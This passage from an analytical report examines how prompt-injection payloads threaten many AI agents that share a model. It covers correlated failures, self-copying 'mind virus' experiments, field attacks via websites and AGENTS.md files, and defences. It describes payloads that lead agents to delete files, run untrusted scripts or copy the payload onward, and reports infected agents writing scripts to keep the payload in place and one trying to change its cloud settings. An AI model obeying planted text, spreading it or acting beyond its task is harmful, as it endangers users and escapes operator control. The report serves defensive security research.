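This assumes that every payload has the same 5% chance of working on every agent. Real payloads differ, because some exploit a weakness in the model and others don't. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each payload its own success rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). Every agent that reads the payload then fails at that rate. If *p* is the average rate, *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' outcomes on the same payload, the standard deviation of the number lost is

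√( *n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from 7 to 98. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, since researchers don't seem to have measured this correlation across deployed agents.

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents lost | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 98 |
| Chance of losing no agents | Practically zero | 32% |
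| Chance of losing more than 200 | Practically zero | 8% |
| Chance of losing more than 500 | Practically zero | 0.8% |

In the correlated case, more than half of payloads work less than 1% of the time, while the most successful 8% cause about half of the losses. Someone who had seen only a few payloads would probably underestimate the danger.

Adding more agents doesn't even out the results either. With a million agents and independent failures, losses would average 50,000, with a standard deviation of only about 220. If the failures had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 97,000.

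Leong's experiments suggest roughly how large the correlation could be. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average success rate (0.24) and the spread between messages (0.30), both given earlier, imply a correlation of about 0.5 (0.30² divided by 0.24 × 0.76). Leong's own estimates for two other models were 0.97 and zero. These figures come from repeating each message in one setup, so they apply to identical agents doing identical work. Different harnesses and tasks would probably lower the correlation.

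Correlation also makes private testing more useful to an attacker. If every payload worked 5% of the time, comparing payloads would gain the attacker nothing. If their success rates varied as in the right-hand column, an attacker who could measure the rates of 100 payloads exactly would have a 55% chance of finding at least one that works on more than half of the agents. The real gain would be smaller, because the attacker measures each rate with some error and in a context that differs from the targets'.

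### Harm that depends on how many agents act

Some attacks do little harm unless many agents respond at once. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, describe several attacks of this kind. The authors work at Google DeepMind and use "trap" for any online content designed to mislead a visiting agent. They argue that agents with similar training data or base architectures will probably respond to the same signal in similar ways, and they call attacks on such group behaviour systemic traps. They list five:

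- **Congestion traps** draw many agents to the same limited resource at the same time.
- **Interdependence cascades** start with a small false signal, which grows as agents react to one another's reactions.
- **Tacit collusion** uses a public signal, such as a manipulated demand index, to help pricing agents settle on high prices without communicating.
- **Compositional fragment traps** split a payload into harmless-looking pieces that become an attack when agents pool what they have read.
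- **Sybil attacks** use many fake agents, all run by one attacker, to sway a group's decision.

The first three depend most directly on agents responding alike. For example, a false report of a shortage might make purchasing agents rush to order from one supplier that can handle only 100 extra orders. If 1,000 agents each have a 5% chance of believing the report, they would almost never place more than 100 orders if they responded independently, but would do so about 16% of the time if their responses had a correlation of 0.2. Each order could be within its buyer's rules, so a security test of one agent might find nothing wrong.

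Franklin and colleagues compare cascades to the 2010 "Flash Crash", when a large automated sell order set off rapid trading among other programs and prices collapsed. The crash involved ordinary trading algorithms and was not a planted attack. The evidence on congestion comes mainly from game theory and simulated learning agents. The evidence on Sybil attacks is more direct, because researchers have used false traffic data to make navigation apps send drivers into a jam.

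The paper describes systemic traps as more theoretical than several other categories. Franklin was less cautious in a social media post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true if a proof of concept can come from a simulation or a different kind of software. Neither statement shows that anyone could cause a market crash or a supply shortage through today's language-model agents.

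### Failure that looks like agreement

Companies sometimes have several agents check the same work, assuming one will catch what another misses. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains why this can fail when the agents share a model, a problem it calls monoculture collapse. One misleading document can affect every checker in the same way. The operator then sees several confident agents agree, just as they would if they were right.

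Suppose three agents check invoices, and each misses a certain kind of forgery 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 in the beta-binomial model, all three miss it about 3.9% of the time, nearly 40 times as often as with independent errors. If they always fail together, all three miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third checkers add nothing.

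A payload that persuades an agent may also persuade the judge model that reviews the agent's actions, if the judge runs on the same model and reads the same document. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. This is a weak test by itself, because good checkers also agree when the answer is clear.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

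Checkers that each use a different model may be less independent than they seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

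Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to almost anyone, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features.

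They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would have got none.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement says little about whether they share weaknesses. Their measure is

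similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A value of zero means that the models are no more alike than that, and 1 means that they agree completely. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gave to each option.

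Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unknown.

These are ordinary errors, though, not responses to attacks. Two models may make the same mistake about history and still respond differently to a message supposedly from a manager. Developers also train models to resist attacks, which could make the models' weaknesses less similar even as their factual errors become more similar. Systemic adversarial robustness, described in the previous section, is more relevant to an attacker because it is based on attacks. The error studies mainly show that having different developers is poor evidence that models are independent.

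### When agents pass the payload on

In the examples so far, each agent reads the payload where the attacker put it. An agent could also copy the payload into a message or a shared file, where other agents read it and do the same. If each infected agent meets *k* others and infects each with probability *p*, it causes *kp* new infections on average. The payload spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

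With four contacts per agent and a 50% success rate, the number of new infections doubles in each round and passes 1,000 in the tenth. With a 5% success rate, one infected agent leads to an average of 0.25 further infections in total. A payload that works 5% of the time can therefore do a lot of damage on a popular website but would hardly spread from agent to agent.

Running agents on a mix of models helps more against a payload that spreads between agents than against one planted on a web page. Suppose the payload works 50% of the time on one model and never on any other. If the share of agents on the vulnerable model falls from 100% to 40%, a planted page compromises 40% as many agents as before. But an infected agent with four contacts now causes an average of 0.8 new infections, down from 2, so the payload dies out instead of spreading.

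Researchers demonstrated self-copying attacks well before most people had agents of their own. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari (2024), described injected prompts that spread between agents in the same system. Also in 2024, Gu and colleagues placed a specially altered image in one simulated agent's memory. The image spread through conversations between pairs of agents until almost all of a large population misbehaved.

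Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, note that such attacks relied on shared memory that stored exact copies of incoming text and images, so the software did the copying. GIGA, a method Yu, Hu and colleagues presented at about the same time, used strings that made a model repeat them as soon as it read them. These strings spread well but left the agents unable to do any other work, which would make an infection easy to notice.

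### Experiments with mind viruses

Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied payloads that spread by persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents to pass it on once they adopt it. To create examples, they had a language model repeatedly revise candidate texts and kept the ones that spread best.

In the first experiment, six coding agents worked on a shared project. The researchers put the payload in the system prompt of one agent, which could only send messages. The other agents could write files, run commands and keep a private memory. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if a judge model found that its memory file clearly promoted the new belief by the end.

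Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were harmful. One promoted the dominance of one country, and the other promoted the dominance of AI over humans. The harmless beliefs spread among agents on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but the harmful ones generally spread only on Gemini. In a wider comparison, belief in AI supremacy also spread on DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

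Infected Gemini agents sometimes stopped coding and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change settings on the cloud platform that hosted it. Passing the belief on was harder than adopting it. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which had to persuade the rest, few infections spread past that second agent.

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, so the payload could survive only in files. Each newly infected agent then met fresh agents. One file, modelled on a file in OpenClaw, mattered most because the agent could edit it and the harness inserted its contents into the agent's system prompt.

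The payloads in this test also contained an instruction to act. The four actions ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files or running an unknown installation script. For each action, the search found a payload that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attempt to make agents leak secrets failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

| Where the sender kept the payload | Next agent infected | Sender didn't pass it on effectively | Next agent didn't adopt it |
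|---|---|---|---|
| Placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| In the file added to its system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the agents that caught the payload from another agent, 88% stored it in the file that fed their system prompt. Their average success rate was therefore about 50%, and an infected agent would have to meet about two new agents to keep the infection going. That is not many, but the conditions were favourable because most of the agents had nothing else to do and the setup connected them to each other automatically.

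Infected agents with coding tasks often became distracted and failed to pass the payload on. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious. An agent with an empty identity file was easier to infect, but a fully described personality, such as a pirate's, gave no reliable protection.

### What carried over in these experiments

Resistance varied greatly between models. Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action payloads even when the researchers placed them in its own file, and it warned the other agent instead of trying to infect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, so a model's resistance to one kind of payload was a poor guide to its resistance to another.

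Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran a small test of whether payloads transfer between harnesses. They took six payloads developed in the coding team and tried them in the chain, using models on which the payloads had been developed. Two failed to infect even the first agent, and one spread past a few agents only with difficulty. The other three lasted for ten steps, but the agents that carried them showed only weak signs of the original belief.

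Messages often changed as agents reworded them. One payload about American dominance eventually became a message of concern for the computer infrastructure the agents ran on. It kept spreading but no longer served its original purpose. Payloads with instructions to copy the text exactly changed less, but those instructions made the attempt to spread more obvious.

### The effect of one warning paragraph

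The researchers then added a short warning to the agents' instructions. It described mind viruses and told agents to refuse any request to both do something and pass the request on to the next agent. The warning almost completely stopped the action payloads from spreading. In many cases, the protected agent persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its file.

A defence that stops known payloads may fail once an attacker adapts to it, as happened with KataGo. To test this, the researchers reran their search against Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning. The search tried more than 150 payloads over 15 rounds of revision, and none spread beyond the first new agent. In rare cases that agent carried out the action but refused to pass the request on.

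That is good evidence that the warning works on one model against one kind of search. Papadopoulos and colleagues think it works because their payloads had to make copying a central, explicit instruction, which is what agents are warned to look for. They did not combine the payloads with known jailbreaks, which might make an agent ignore the warning.

The same reasoning suggests that the warning would do less against text planted on a website. A payload designed to make a purchasing agent place one order doesn't need to include a request for copies, which is what made the mind viruses recognizable. In rare cases, agents acted on the payload but refused to pass it on. A planted attack could still succeed against such agents because it needs only the action.

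### Self-copying messages on a real network

In *Agents in the Wild* (2026), Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for spread outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They date the start of the site's rapid growth to 30 January 2026. Many of the site's agents use OpenClaw, but their owners can choose different models, so a weakness in one model would not affect them all.

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, searched the rest for phrases associated with attempts to spread, and used Sonnet 4.6 to judge the results. This left about 2,000 apparent attempts by roughly 400 authors. The team then searched for similar posts, shared links and repeated phrases to see whether other agents had passed the messages on.

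They found no confirmed case of sustained spread from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation in future posts. Seven accounts that posted on nearly the same schedule made most of the posts. Some other agents followed the invitation but did not spread it effectively, since activity quickly stopped when the seven accounts stopped posting.

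A second campaign promoted an invented religion, Crustafarianism, and included instructions for agents to install software that replaced their identity files. Activity continued slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down. But the campaign was also popular with people, so human owners may have caused some of the later posts. Fewer than ten posts with the installation instructions came from other agents.

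Human involvement makes all such counts uncertain. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the regular posting cycle of OpenClaw agents to separate posts they made on their own from posts prompted by people. Li concluded that people had driven most of the viral stories about agents on Moltbook finding religion or turning against humanity. A repost on the site is therefore weak evidence that a payload persuaded an agent.

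The search would probably also have missed subtler attempts to spread, because it looked for explicit ones. It covered only posts, so it would not have detected an agent that read a payload and sent its owner's password to a stranger. The finding is better evidence against a large outbreak of self-copying posts than against ordinary injection on the site.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) found many Moltbook posts that could be used for ordinary injection. It classed 18.28% of the posts it studied as toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to collect passwords and to make agents install untrusted skills. Some coordinated campaigns produced thousands of posts within minutes. An attacker who can post at that rate has little need for a self-copying message, because any post can already reach any agent on the site.

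### Attacks in the field

Attackers are also planting text on ordinary websites. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

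Every agent that visits a website can read text hidden there, so an attacker can reuse one injection against all of them. The harm depends on how many agents obey it. The injections in *BrowseSafe++*, which came mostly from real websites, worked between 0.5% and 4% of the time before anyone adapted them. At those rates, an injection would succeed against 5 to 40 of every 1,000 visiting agents on average, which could still be profitable if each success produced a payment.

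An attack on a widely used product could reach many agents that share both a harness and a model. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 case study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which one carefully written email could make the assistant send private information to an outsider. An email that works on one customer's assistant could plausibly work on another's, because both use the same product. The case study establishes that the product had this weakness, but it does not show one email working on many customers.

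A payload can also reach many agents through files they load as instructions. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) describes an attack that used AGENTS.md, a file in which software projects keep instructions for coding agents. Every agent that works on a copy of the project may read the same file. This route could be more dangerous than a web page, since Wei and colleagues found that agents obeyed payloads in skill files more often than payloads on websites.

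News coverage often mixes research demonstrations with real incidents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and agents' stored memories. These results show that determined researchers can find weaknesses in current products, but they don't count as criminal attacks.

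Some agents outside the seven main accounts followed the Moltbook invitation, which is the clearest field evidence that one text influenced several agents. The request was fairly harmless, and there is no breakdown of the agents' models, so the case doesn't show that a shared model made them more likely to comply. The websites Zscaler found show an attempt to reach many agents with the same text, which is weaker evidence than several agents obeying it.

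None of these cases shows that an attacker probed a copy of a model for response tendencies and then used the results against other people's agents. The hidden text on websites could have come from guesswork or published examples. Criminals who build injection tools presumably test them, but trying drafts until one works is different from measuring how a model responds to urgency or authority.

Such probing would also be hard for outsiders to detect. An attacker's questions would look much like any other customer's, and the main record of them would be in the model developer's logs. If the model's weights are public, the attacker could run it on a private computer and leave no record with anyone else. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that attackers aren't doing this.

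## What reduces the risk?

Defenders can act while an attacker probes the model, when an agent reads the payload, when the attacker relies on other agents responding the same way, and when an agent attempts the harmful action. Most of the evidence concerns training models to resist injected instructions and limiting what agents can do. Measures against probing have less direct evidence, but some arithmetic shows where they would work poorly.

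### Making probing harder

A developer that keeps its weights private receives every query to the model. It can limit the number of queries from each account, check who owns the account and look for suspicious sets of queries.

Query limits would probably not stop a small experiment. Detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 20% takes about 392 queries. An attacker who spread them over ten accounts and a week would send fewer than six per account per day. Leong's program needed 62 queries to find a message that worked. A limit strict enough to prevent such experiments would also block ordinary customers, whose agents may make hundreds of queries in one job.

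Query limits would hinder an attacker more if they wanted a full map of the model's tendencies, because testing seven cues in 16 contexts with the same precision would take about 44,000 queries. Limits therefore push attackers towards trial and error in a single setup, which should produce payloads that work less well on other agents.

Some developers already check identities for particular uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes identity checks for people who want advanced help with cybersecurity. But an attacker doesn't need special access to probe a model with ordinary questions, such as whether a deadline justifies skipping a second quote. Checking every customer's identity would make it more expensive to run many accounts, though an attacker could still steal accounts or buy access through a reseller.

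Matched prompts are recognisable because the same request arrives many times with one sentence changed, but companies testing their own agents send them too. Suppose 100 of a developer's 10 million accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 attackers' accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

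Query logs may be more useful after an attack. If someone finds a payload on a website, the developer could search the logs for earlier drafts and identify the account that sent them. This works only if the developer kept the logs and the attacker tested the drafts on that developer's service.

None of these measures applies to a model with public weights, which an attacker can run privately without limits. An attacker can also develop attacks on a public model and send only the best ones to a related private model.

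### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers can weaken a response tendency by training the model on attacks that exploit it. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find successful prompt injections and trained GPT-5.6 against them before wider release. Training against injections is harder than training against jailbreaks because the model can't just refuse; it has to ignore the injected instructions and still finish its task. A purchasing agent that stops work whenever a supplier's page looks suspicious avoids the attack but fails to place the order.

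A larger collection of attacks doesn't always produce a more robust model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice cases. PISmith broke 69% of the cases on Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The paper then trained the models on each collection and tested them with three kinds of attack absent from both collections.

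One training method rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and the other teaches it to imitate the actions it takes when no injection is present. The figures below are the highest success rates among the three test attacks. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed to look for new strategies.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
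|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. He et al. think this is partly because PISmith reused a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete, and changed only the wording. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

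To check for repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked and reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or fell, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on that model, so the problem seems to be repetition rather than size.

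But the evidence for harm from PISmith's larger collection is thin. Each rate comes from 40 cases, so three of the four gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer amount to one or two cases. The fourth gap is larger, at 19 hijacked cases against 11, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points if the trials are independent. The team also chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The rates therefore describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

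The attack success rate can also fall because the agent has become less capable. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama model completed 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. The complete PIPETTE method avoids this loss by training the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request and by giving it feedback on individual words as well as the final result. With this method, the Llama model completed 41% of ordinary tasks.

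In another test by He and colleagues, an automated attacker made up to 248 attempts per case, revising its text each time. Training with the complete method cut the attacker's success rate from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. The attacker ran on a model with only 4 billion weights and had no instructions tailored to the defence, so a stronger attacker might do better.

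These results matter because an attacker who measures a model's response tendencies could find what its training missed. A model trained on thousands of false claims about completed tasks may still be manipulated by a false deadline. Developers can look for such gaps with the same matched prompts and add the missing kinds of attack to the training data.

### How robust current models are

Developers publish injection results in their system cards, but they measure success differently from test to test. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red adapts its attacks by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. OpenAI averages the results over all queries. Gray Swan's external test uses attacks selected from earlier contests, and OpenAI reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

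The GPT-5.6 figure from OpenAI's own test also appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The figures for two cheaper GPT-6 models come second-hand from Cross's (2026) *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Digital Applied (2026) gives Claude coding results from the June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Test | Attempts counted | Do attacks adapt? | Attack success rate |
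|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | Yes | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | Yes | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | Yes | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | Yes | 4.20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks | Any success in 15 | No | 27.0% |
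| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks | Any success in 15 | No | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding attacks | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding attacks | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, and Anthropic has tested Mythos 5.1.

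The table doesn't support a ranking of GPT against Claude. If 0.41% is a rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, the model is far more robust. The Gray Swan result for GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about 0.6% per attempt, assuming equally difficult scenarios and independent attempts.

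Repeated attack attempts usually aren't independent. In one test of the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts when extra safeguards were added. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% within 24 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

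How an agent is deployed also affects the risk. Willison (2026) describes a test in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak a secret. None succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. The agent's system prompt explicitly prohibited revealing secrets or running commands because of an email, which may have helped. The volume of email also led Google to suspend the agent's account, so limiting incoming messages can slow an attacker who needs repeated attempts.

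For an attacker who tests privately, the average success rate matters less than that of the best payload. GPT-6 Astra's average of 0.21% could mean that every attack works about twice in 1,000 attempts, or that about two attacks in 1,000 always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who found an attack that always works could publish it and expect it to work on agents whose contexts resemble the test. A system card would be more informative about this threat if it also gave each attack's success rate over repeated trials.

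OpenAI's indirect test is also limited because the company uses GPT-Red to train its models. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Doing the same for injection tests would make the injection figures more convincing.

### Making agents less alike

Operators can make attacks transfer less reliably between agents by varying the instructions, models or checkers that the agents use. Varying the instructions takes little work, and keeping them private makes the target's context harder to reproduce. But in tests by Jain and colleagues, a paragraph about trusting the main task stopped one kind of attack and barely affected another. Rewording the instructions without closing their gaps would leave agents open to the same payload.

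Using several models limits how many agents one payload can reach, but it can raise the average loss. Suppose a planted payload takes over agents at the rates from the public contest, 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 1,000 agents on Opus, the expected loss is 5 agents. Moving half of them to Gemini raises the expected loss ninefold, to 45. The mixed group is still better protected against a payload that works on every Opus agent, because the 500 Gemini agents would survive.

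Using a mix of models makes more sense when they are about equally robust, because the average loss stays the same while a payload that works on only one model affects fewer agents. Including slightly weaker models may also be acceptable if the main danger is a payload that spreads between agents, because a mixed population can stop the spread.

An operator who switched half of its agents from Qwen3.6-27B to the Llama model would get fewer successful attacks but much less work done. Without any added defence, the adaptive search by He and colleagues succeeded in 17.5% of cases on Llama and 70% on Qwen. However, Llama completed only 40% of ordinary tasks, compared with 94% for Qwen.

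Using a different model as a checker can be a cheaper way to add protection. Suppose an agent follows a payload 5% of the time and the checker misses 20% of those cases. The harmful action then goes through 1% of the time. If the checker shares the agent's weakness and misses 60%, the rate is 3%. A weak model used as an agent gives attackers a new target, but a weak checker that can only block actions can't make the agent easier to hijack. It can still delay legitimate work by blocking too much.

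Operators can also put their most resistant model where outside text enters the system. Claude's summaries left out the payload's code in all 40 of Wang's trials, so a resistant model can sometimes keep an attack from reaching a weaker one.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Limits on an agent's actions work even if the model doesn't detect an attack. If the purchasing agent can order only from approved suppliers and spend at most $500 a day, a payload can't make it send $50,000 to a stranger. The harness or the payment system has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow a spending rule in its system prompt.

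Separating data from instructions goes further. In a system called CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads outside text but can't use tools. Because the plan is already fixed, an instruction on a supplier's page can't add a step to it. False information can still do harm. If the plan is to buy from the cheapest supplier, a false price can change which supplier gets the order, even if nothing on the page looks like an instruction.

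He et al. compared CaMeL with other defences on Qwen3-4B, using five kinds of fixed attack. These defences included Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and PromptGuard, which discards text that a classifier flags.

| Defence | Attacks that worked | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
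| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

PromptGuard removes whole documents, so the agent also loses information it needs. CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks but struggles with tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. PIPETTE looks best on every measure, but it is the researchers' own method. The attack was also fixed, so it couldn't adjust to any of these defences. CaMeL's protection should depend less on how the model tends to respond, which makes it attractive when many agents share one model.

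Another safeguard is to ask the user to confirm consequential actions. OpenAI tested a policy for when the agent should ask for approval on difficult workplace tasks with no attacker. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% on GPT-6 Astra. It didn't reduce the rate of data leaks on Astra, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

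These results may not hold under attack, because the policy is an instruction and a payload could cause the agent to ignore it. A harness that withholds payment until the user approves doesn't have this weakness, but it depends on the user, who may stop reading the requests if every small order produces one. Requiring approval only for large payments, new recipients and irreversible actions keeps the number of requests manageable.

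Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested four measures together on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They signed messages between agents and recorded where each message came from, checked text entering or leaving each agent, gave each agent only the tools its role required, and monitored messages for unusual patterns. With all four in place, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

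| Where the attack entered or aimed | Before | With all four measures |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and outside documents | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The agent that coordinates the others | 28% | 3.4% |

Against attacks that plant text where agents will read it, checking the text was the most effective single measure, cutting the success rate from 43% to 9.5%. Restricting agents' tools cut the rate only to 34%, but it blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. An operator needs both, because checking makes an attack less likely to work and restricting tools reduces the damage if it does.

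The exact size of the overall improvement is doubtful. The final rates average about 3.2% instead of 4.2% when weighted by the number of attack types in each row. More importantly, Paul and Nandy refined their payloads against a system protected only by its prompts, then used a fixed set of 50 per attack type. An attacker who could practise against the full defence would probably do better. The three models were also old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3), and each reported rate was the highest among them.

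Signing messages may help less in practice than in this test. A signature confirms which agent sent a message, but an agent deceived by a payload can still sign a harmful one. Text checks can raise false alarms. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of cases, and their typical job involved 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, about 30% of jobs would have at least one false alarm.

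### One repair for every copy

Shared weights also help defenders. A developer that trains out a weakness can improve every agent that moves to the new weights, without knowing who runs those agents or what they do. An attack found on the purchasing agent can lead to a fix that also protects the calendar assistant.

In OpenAI's own test, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, if 1,000 agents each faced one such attack, moving them all from Sol to Astra would cut the expected number of successes from about 38 to 2. If 100 of them stayed on Sol, the expected number would be about 5.7, with 3.8 of those from the 100 agents that hadn't moved.

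Several things can delay a repair. The developer first has to learn of the weakness, and private probing may leave no sign that anyone has found one. Training and testing a new model then take time. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, about ten weeks after the GPT-5.6 card. Operators may also keep an old version because an update could change how their agent does its ordinary work. Fine-tuned and distilled models need their own repairs, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

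Cheaper models may not get the full benefit. In another of OpenAI's tests, a simulated message board contained planted instructions to act improperly. When agents found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and GPT-6 Astra in none. The figures Cross gives for OpenAI's indirect test show a similar gap between Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 models. Cross's figure for GPT-6 Luna is slightly worse than the 2.94% TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Luna as substantially more robust than its predecessor, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

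Changing an agent's instructions can be faster than retraining the model. A warning paragraph stopped self-copying payloads in laboratory tests, and a developer could add similar text to its own products within a day. Other companies' agents would get it only if their operators adopted it. Either kind of repair may stop known attacks without removing the underlying weakness, as happened with KataGo, so the developer has to keep attacking the repaired system.

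### Testing on agents the attacker has not seen

In ordinary security tests, the attacker can work on the same agent that is scored at the end, so the tests don't show whether an attack developed on one agent threatens other people's agents. According to Lambda, testing each kind of agent separately isn't enough either, because some attacks work in several kinds of job.

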